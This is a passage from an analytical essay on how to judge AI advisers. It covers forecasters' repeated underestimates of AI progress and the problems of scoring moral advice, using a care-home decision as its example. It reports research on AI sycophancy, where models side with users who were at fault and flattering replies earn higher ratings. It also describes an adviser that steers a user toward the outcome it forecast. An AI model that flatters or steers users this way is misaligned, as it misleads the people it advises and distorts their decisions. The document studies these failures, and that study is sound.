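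Alexander had to decide how far to trust such a record when he asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, which he and his allies were working towards. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. He set these figures aside, arguing that the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters have proved themselves, but admitted that it looked bad to do this the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his views. His argument has some merit, because forecasters with good records elsewhere have done unusually badly on AI.

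### Forecasts of AI progress

AI is a good test of early questions and of records in other fields, because it changes fast enough for forecasts to settle and many skilled forecasters have tried to predict it. They have repeatedly underestimated its progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. In 2022, participants in the tournament on threats to humanity underestimated AI on all four benchmarks that have settled. On average, superforecasters had given the results a probability of 9.7% and experts in the field 24.6%. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) adds later misses, including his own. The table lists some of the clearest misses.

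| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH by June 2022 | 12.7% | about 50% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
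| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most other people's. The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve an open problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize for each, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. That summer, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening during the year at 5%. AI forecasters that match people on ordinary questions had therefore made the same mistake as people, and the agreement between them had not prevented it.

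Alexander reports that some experts do not think these misses show a special problem with forecasting AI. One argument is that the surprises are not independent. Suppose forecasters gave fast progress a 10% chance, and fast progress would produce all four of the 2022 tournament's surprising results. The chance of all four was then 10%, not the one in 10,000 it would be if each had a separate 10% chance, and well-calibrated forecasters should expect a surprise of that size now and then. Lists of failures also tend to leave out forecasts that did well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a survey in which 352 AI scientists had predicted 32 milestones, and judged the pace they predicted "just right" overall.

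Repeated misses are harder to excuse, because forecasters could have adjusted after each one. If forecasters correctly give results as high as the actual ones a 25% chance in each of four separate rounds, the chance of seeing such results all four times is about 1 in 256. The contests of 2021 and 2023 and the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 are at least partly separate rounds. Todd also identifies two errors in his own early forecasts. He put too little weight on the faster trend that began in 2024, and he expected benchmark scores to rise by a steady number of points. In practice, a rise from 2% to 4% tends to be followed by a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both errors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a related error in two long-range models of AI progress. Both underestimated yearly growth in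 effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate change too. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, predicted very fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and he considers them right so far. In the 2022 tournament, the same people who underestimated AI overestimated green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Adjusting those forecasts on the assumption that skilled forecasters expect too little change would have made them worse.

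Some of the dispute is about what to measure. The evaluator METR estimates how long a task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of this kind with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam and Todd can both be right, because forecasters may have underestimated benchmark scores while people who read those scores as a measure of real work expected too much. Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark score doesn't settle how much real work AI can do, which is what most people care about.

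Verdicts on these forecasts can also come too early. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March the estimate for a new model was about 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, close to Cotra's January forecast.

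A user who knows this record has some reason to raise an adviser's forecasts of benchmark scores. The record is much less useful for deciding how far to raise them, or whether to change a forecast about revenue, jobs or a treaty. Todd's benchmark forecasts were far too low, but he also predicted that the leading AI companies' yearly revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, and he now thinks that may be too high.

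## Moral and personal advice: no outcome settles who was right

Some questions people ask AI advisers will never be settled by what happens later, whereas a forecast for 2040 eventually will be, even if too late to be useful. Suppose a woman asks whether to move her frail mother into a care home. The mother has a 0.4 chance of a serious fall in the coming year if she stays in her own house, and a 0.2 chance if she moves. But moving would also harm her, because she would lose her garden, her neighbours and much of her say over how she spends the day.

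Let *F* be the harm of a serious fall and *M* the harm that a year in the home does apart from falls. Staying has an expected harm of 0.4*F* and moving has one of 0.2*F* + *M*, so moving is the better choice if

*M* < 0.2*F*.

This is the threshold rule from the tornado forecasts. The telegraph company knew what a repair crew cost, but the daughter does not know how bad the move would be compared with a fall, and that is much of what she is asking. Two advisers might answer her as follows.

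| | Harm of the move (*M*) | Expected harm if she stays | Expected harm if she moves | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 0.1*F* | 0.4*F* | 0.3*F* | Move |
| Adviser B | 0.3*F* | 0.4*F* | 0.5*F* | Stay |

Advisers A and B both know the two probabilities exactly, so they would get the same Brier score however many families they advised. If the mother moves and falls within a month, her fall favours neither adviser, because both gave it the same chance. The same is true of any record of falls, whereas a century of records would slightly favour one of two advisers who disagreed about pandemics.

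Part of the disagreement about *M* may be factual. Perhaps A expects the mother to make friends in the home and B expects her to eat alone. Researchers could check such predictions by following people who moved into such homes. But the advisers could agree on every fact about her life in the home and still disagree about whether that life is a tenth as bad as a broken hip or nearly a third as bad.

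### Where the framework fails

Quality, in Murphy's sense, is the match between a forecast and an observation, and nobody can observe the right ratio of *M* to *F*.

Value fails as a measure for a different reason. It measures how much better off a user is with the advice, which requires knowing what the user is trying to achieve. The sales representative choosing a road wanted to spend less time driving, but the daughter is partly asking what she should want. Only A's advice has value if her aim is to keep her mother safe, and only B's does if her aim is to let her mother live as she chooses. An evaluator who picks one of these aims has answered the question that the adviser was supposed to answer.

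There may not even be a right ratio. Some philosophers hold that goods such as safety and independence are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. Suppose the daughter thinks hard and finds neither option better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as a room with a nicer view, would make it the better choice. But often she would still find neither better after such an improvement, which suggests that the options were never equal. Others reply that she is unsure of the ratio. If there is only a range of right ratios, say from 0.1 to 0.3, then A and B both give acceptable advice, and an evaluator who accepts only one answer will wrongly fail one of them.

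Value in Murphy's sense is also value to the person who decides, and here the daughter decides but her mother is the one who would fall or move. Suppose the daughter drives to her mother's house every evening, and not having to is worth 0.15*F* to her. If her relief counts in full, moving is right whenever *M* is below 0.35*F*, and even B should recommend it. If her relief should not count against her mother's wish to stay at home, the threshold remains 0.2*F*. Advice that pleased daughters but harmed their mothers could score well in a trial that measured only how users fared.

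A family's later approval of a decision is weak evidence that the advice was good, because people adapt to what they have chosen. Suppose that after a year, 90% of families who moved a parent are glad they did, and 90% of families who didn't move a parent are glad they didn't. An adviser who always recommended moving and one who never did would have equally satisfied users.

Advice can also change moral judgements directly. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, an early version of ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five, although only the wording of the question differed. Its advice influenced what readers thought was right. The analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. By contrast, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people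 adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. But a competent adviser could give good justifications for either answer about the care home.

### What satisfaction ratings measure

Developers can easily ask users whether they liked the advice, but people like advice that agrees with them. Researchers call an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree too readily "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had blamed the writer in every case. On average, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

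The researchers then ran three experiments. In two, people imagined being at fault in such a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how answers differed between people who received the flattering version and those who received the critical one.

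| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and trusted their source more.

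Calling the effect on amends harmful means assuming that these people should have made amends. For the imagined quarrels, the evidence for that is a Reddit vote, which is itself a collection of moral opinions. The case against satisfaction ratings does not depend on this assumption. Each person saw a randomly assigned reply, and people rated the reply higher when it took their side. Suppose the daughter wants to move her mother and her brother wants their mother to stay. An adviser who agreed with each of them in private would probably please both while giving them opposite advice.

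Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied what people like about flattering chatbots. In one study, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Of the participants, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the one that agreed. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. In another study, 391 people rated a flattering chatbot above a neutral one for emotional support and validation, but not clearly for practical advice and new perspectives. Feeling understood is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the advice was good.

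Ibrahim and colleagues also found that, among 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues had compared flattery with criticism, so some of the effect they found may come from criticism making people more apologetic. They left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as agreement, which could also explain why Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference.

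Asking users again later does not solve the problem. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. On a five-point scale of whether the advice had made them feel better, they scored it about one point higher than those who had not followed it. But the difference was just as large in the hobby group, and the two groups' well-being had changed by about the same amount. A developer who surveyed only the people who followed the advice would have found satisfied users without learning whether it had helped them.

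Outside raters have no stake in the dispute, but their ratings raise other problems. Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, raters judged GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, while ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In a separate study, 501 people preferred GPT-3.5-turbo's moral explanations to those of other members of the public.

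The dilemmas had no answer key, so "more morally correct" means only that the raters found the advice more convincing. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its advantage. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes a similar objection to an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024). In that experiment, 299 US adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing which was which. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results call for caution, given how hard The Ethicist's questions are. The ratings do show that people would probably listen to such an adviser, which makes it more important whether the advice is right.

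### What would count as ground truth

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, there is a ground truth about how much the mother's independence matters compared with a broken hip, even if it is a range and not a single number, but people have only their own judgement to find it with. The considered opinions of thoughtful people are then evidence, somewhat like readings from a rain gauge. Unlike a gauge, which can be compared with a different kind of instrument, a moral judgement can be tested only against arguments that rest on other moral judgements.

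Some moral realists identify what is good with something measurable, such as well-being. For them, data on how care-home residents fare would bear directly on the answer. But those data could not show that well-being is what matters, and adviser B might say that other things matter too.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this independent kind, but they disagree about what is left:

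- Subjectivists say that what is right depends on somebody's values. If those are the daughter's, the ground truth is a fact about her, and she may not know it well herself.
- Constructivists, whom philosophers often class as anti-realists, say that the right answer is whatever a suitable process of reflection or agreement would produce.
- Expressivists say that to call the move right is to express an attitude towards it, such as approval. An expressivist can say that A is right, but in doing so takes A's side and does not report a measurement.
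- Error theorists say that moral claims try to describe facts that do not exist. "She ought to move" and "she ought to stay" are then equally untrue, and only the advisers' factual claims can be correct.

When an evaluator asks a panel to reflect on the care home, the meaning of the panel's judgment depends on which theory of morality is true. If realism is true, the judgment is an imperfect measurement of the right answer. If constructivism is true, it may itself be the right answer. If error theory is true, it is only the panel's opinion.

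In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence and found that 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference answer. They object that reasonable people disagree on most complicated moral questions, so no such answer is available outside extreme cases. They would instead ask whether an adviser's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can give adequate reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. Only 10 of the 69 evaluations checked whether verdicts were within an acceptable range.

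Advisers A and B would probably both pass such a test, while an adviser that gave the mother's wishes no weight would probably fail. Using the test doesn't require choosing between moral realism and its rivals, but somebody still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and that is also a moral judgement.

### Predicting what people would endorse

An evaluator could turn the daughter's question into a forecast by asking the adviser to predict what she would endorse after careful reflection. Suppose she spends a month visiting care homes, hears the best case for each option and talks it over with her mother. Before she starts, the adviser gives a 0.7 probability that she will favour the move. The evaluator can observe her decision and, with a few hundred families, can again use the Brier score to assess the adviser's forecasts.

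An advantage of this method is that it measures advice against the user's own values rather than those of the company that built the adviser. It also penalises flattery, because an adviser that just repeats the user's first inclination will lose points whenever reflection changes her mind. If one person's values seem too narrow a standard, a panel can reflect instead.

The evidence so far concerns people's ordinary judgements, not their judgements after reflection. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test in which two older models, GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, predicted how 940 people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated highly with the average ratings but were clearly wrong for 52 of the situations. A high correlation mainly shows that a model can rank actions roughly correctly.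 A ranking can't settle the care home decision, because the advisers already agree that a fall is worse than a year in the home. They disagree about whether it is ten times as bad or about three times as bad, and the decision changes at five times as bad.

Disagreement within a panel causes more trouble. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early system that learned to predict what a medical ethicist would advise. For each training case, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties, including respect for autonomy, applied to each possible response, and said which response was right. The system needed one answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

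A modern adviser can avoid this by stating a probability. If 60% of a panel favours the move, an adviser who says 0.6 is perfectly calibrated. But the daughter learns only how the panel divides, not whether the 60% are right. On another panel, from a place where people expect to look after their parents at home, only 20% might favour the move, and an adviser who said 0.2 would be just as well calibrated.

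A panel's majority views can even contradict each other. Suppose the mother objects to moving, and three panellists think the family should move her only if both the move would do her little enough harm and the family would be entitled to overrule her.

| | Is the harm below 0.2*F*? | May the family overrule her? | Should she move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panellist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second panellist | Yes | No | No |
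| Third panellist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each panellist is consistent, but most accept the first condition, most accept the second, and most reject the conclusion that follows from the two. Snoswell and colleagues give this kind of inconsistency as one reason not to treat a group's combined judgements as ground truth.

Someone must also decide what counts as reflection. The daughter might reach a different view after a weekend than after a month, or if the last argument she heard was for staying. Deciding which procedure's result counts is a normative choice that the forecasts cannot justify. A moral realist will add that people can reflect carefully from bad premises. If the daughter has never thought that her mother's wishes matter much, a month of reflection may not change that.

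The adviser may also influence the outcome it predicts, as a warning to a health ministry can. If the same chatbot guides the daughter's reflection and is scored on predicting the result, it scores best by steering her towards the answer it forecast. Researchers can prevent this in a trial by hiding the forecast and having someone else present the arguments, but in ordinary use the chatbot presents them itself.

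### Grading the reasoning

An evaluator can grade the reasoning behind moral advice, as a teacher gives marks for working, without needing a correct verdict to compare it with. This can also catch an adviser who reaches a defensible conclusion carelessly, for example by never asking what the mother wants.

*MoReBench* (2025) is the most thorough attempt. Its 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each set. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something very damaging, to +3, for something essential. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets. A much shortened set for the care home might include +3 for considering the mother's wishes, +2 for asking whether help at home would reduce the risk, and −3 for suggesting that the daughter mislead her mother about the move. An answer that considered the mother's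 wishes but left out help at home would earn 3 points, plus 3 more for not suggesting that the daughter mislead her. That is 6 of the 8 available points, or 75%.

The researchers checked whether their criteria favoured particular conclusions. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite answers. One set scored 0.53 on average and the other 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the test was small, and the reported statistics are also consistent with a true gap of up to about 0.09. The averages could also hide biases that run in opposite directions in different dilemmas. Still, the criteria did distinguish good reasoning from poor. Models' scores also had almost no correlation with their ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the replies they prefer, which is another reason not to rely on user satisfaction to judge advice.

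A marking scheme that favours neither conclusion cannot be used to choose between them. Advisers A and B could both write excellent essays and still give the daughter opposite recommendations. Grading can rule out some bad advice, but it does not settle how much the move matters compared with a fall.

A low grade is also hard to interpret. The models in *MoReBench* satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underrates the models. They asked models to write marking criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had done. The table shows how much of the experts' criteria each model's own criteria covered, and the model's score when it simply answered the question.

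| Model | Writing criteria | Answering the question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, so a model's grade depends heavily on how the criteria are worded.

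Their results are less reassuring about moral judgement than about moral knowledge. Mistral 7B, a small and old model, covered more of the experts' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Listing the relevant considerations therefore seems to be the easy part, and the daughter could probably list most of them herself. Zhu and Lazar accept that organising them into a reasonable answer is a different task. None of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether a model's stated reasons had produced its verdict, so they could miss a chatbot that agreed with the daughter to please her and then wrote an excellent justification.

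Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes how an adviser should behave, not how to score it. Under its draft rules, an AI adviser should ask for missing information, point out when a decision is unusually important, and question whether the user should make it quickly or alone. It should also suggest options the user has not considered, disagree openly, and raise neglected ethical considerations without disguising them as part of the answer. The author wrote ideal replies for four scenarios and compared them with replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models often went straight into detailed analysis without questioning how the user had framed the problem. The author spent a couple of days on the note and calls its conclusions "very tentative", but its lists of desirable behaviour could serve as marking criteria.

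Suggesting more options is especially useful because it can resolve a decision without resolving the moral disagreement. Suppose that handrails and a daily visit from a carer would reduce the mother's risk of a fall at home to 0.25, and that having a stranger in the house every day would harm her by 0.02*F*. The expected harm of this option is 0.27*F*, which is lower than that of moving or staying without help by both A's weights (0.3*F* and 0.4*F*) and B's (0.5*F* and 0.4*F*). Both should now recommend help at home, although they still disagree about *M*. An evaluator wouldn't have to side with A or B to give an adviser credit for finding this option.

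Other parts of the proposal do take sides. In one scenario, a senator's aide asks which health bills to promote, and the ideal reply mentions that a bill on pandemic preparedness could matter enormously even though it would win few votes. A grader who thought the bill wasteful would see this as a fault. Forethought also suggests deciding whether to challenge a user's framing of a decision by asking whether the user would be grateful, now or later. That again makes the standard the user's approval, which the adviser may influence.

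### Checking only the facts

A more cautious evaluator would leave the verdict unscored. The adviser would tell the daughter that the chance of a serious fall is 0.4 if her mother stays and 0.2 if she moves, so moving makes sense if a year in the home would be less than a fifth as bad as a fall. The evaluator can score the probabilities and check that the threshold follows from them. Families with different values can use the same answer, just as an airline and a taxi firm can use the same honest probability of fog.

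This approach also keeps the adviser's developer from deciding how millions of families should weigh safety against freedom. That influence is a serious concern because people act on chatbots' advice. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, more than 60% of participants reported following the advice even when the stakes were high. If one popular model gave independence slightly too little weight, many parents who should have stayed might move, and the record of falls would not show the mistake.

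Even the factual part is hard to check, because the two probabilities are forecasts of what each choice would cause. People in care homes are usually frailer than people who still live alone, so researchers would need to compare similar people, such as those on a waiting list who got a place early and those who got one late.

An adviser also has to choose which facts to report. If it gives the risk of a fall and leaves out the risk of loneliness, it makes moving look better. Deciding which falls are "serious" involves a value judgement too. An evaluator who checked only the probabilities would find nothing wrong with an adviser who told the daughter that her mother's wishes do not matter. At a minimum, the evaluator also needs criteria for what an adviser must not leave out and which weightings are unacceptable. People can argue about those criteria but cannot verify them.

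The daughter may also feel that she has received no help. She asked because she could not compare a fall with a year in the home, and the adviser has told her to compare them. The adviser can do more without choosing for her. It could ask her, or better still her mother, how many years in the home would be as bad as one serious fall. An answer above five favours moving. It could then ask how many percentage points the move would have to take off the yearly risk of a fall to be worthwhile. If the mother answers ten years and 30 percentage points, her first answer implies that *M* is 0.1*F* and her second that it is 0.3*F*. The adviser can point out this conflict, as a coherence check does with probabilities that do not fit together, and anyone can verify the arithmetic. The mother still has to decide which answer to change, and that decision determines whether she should move.
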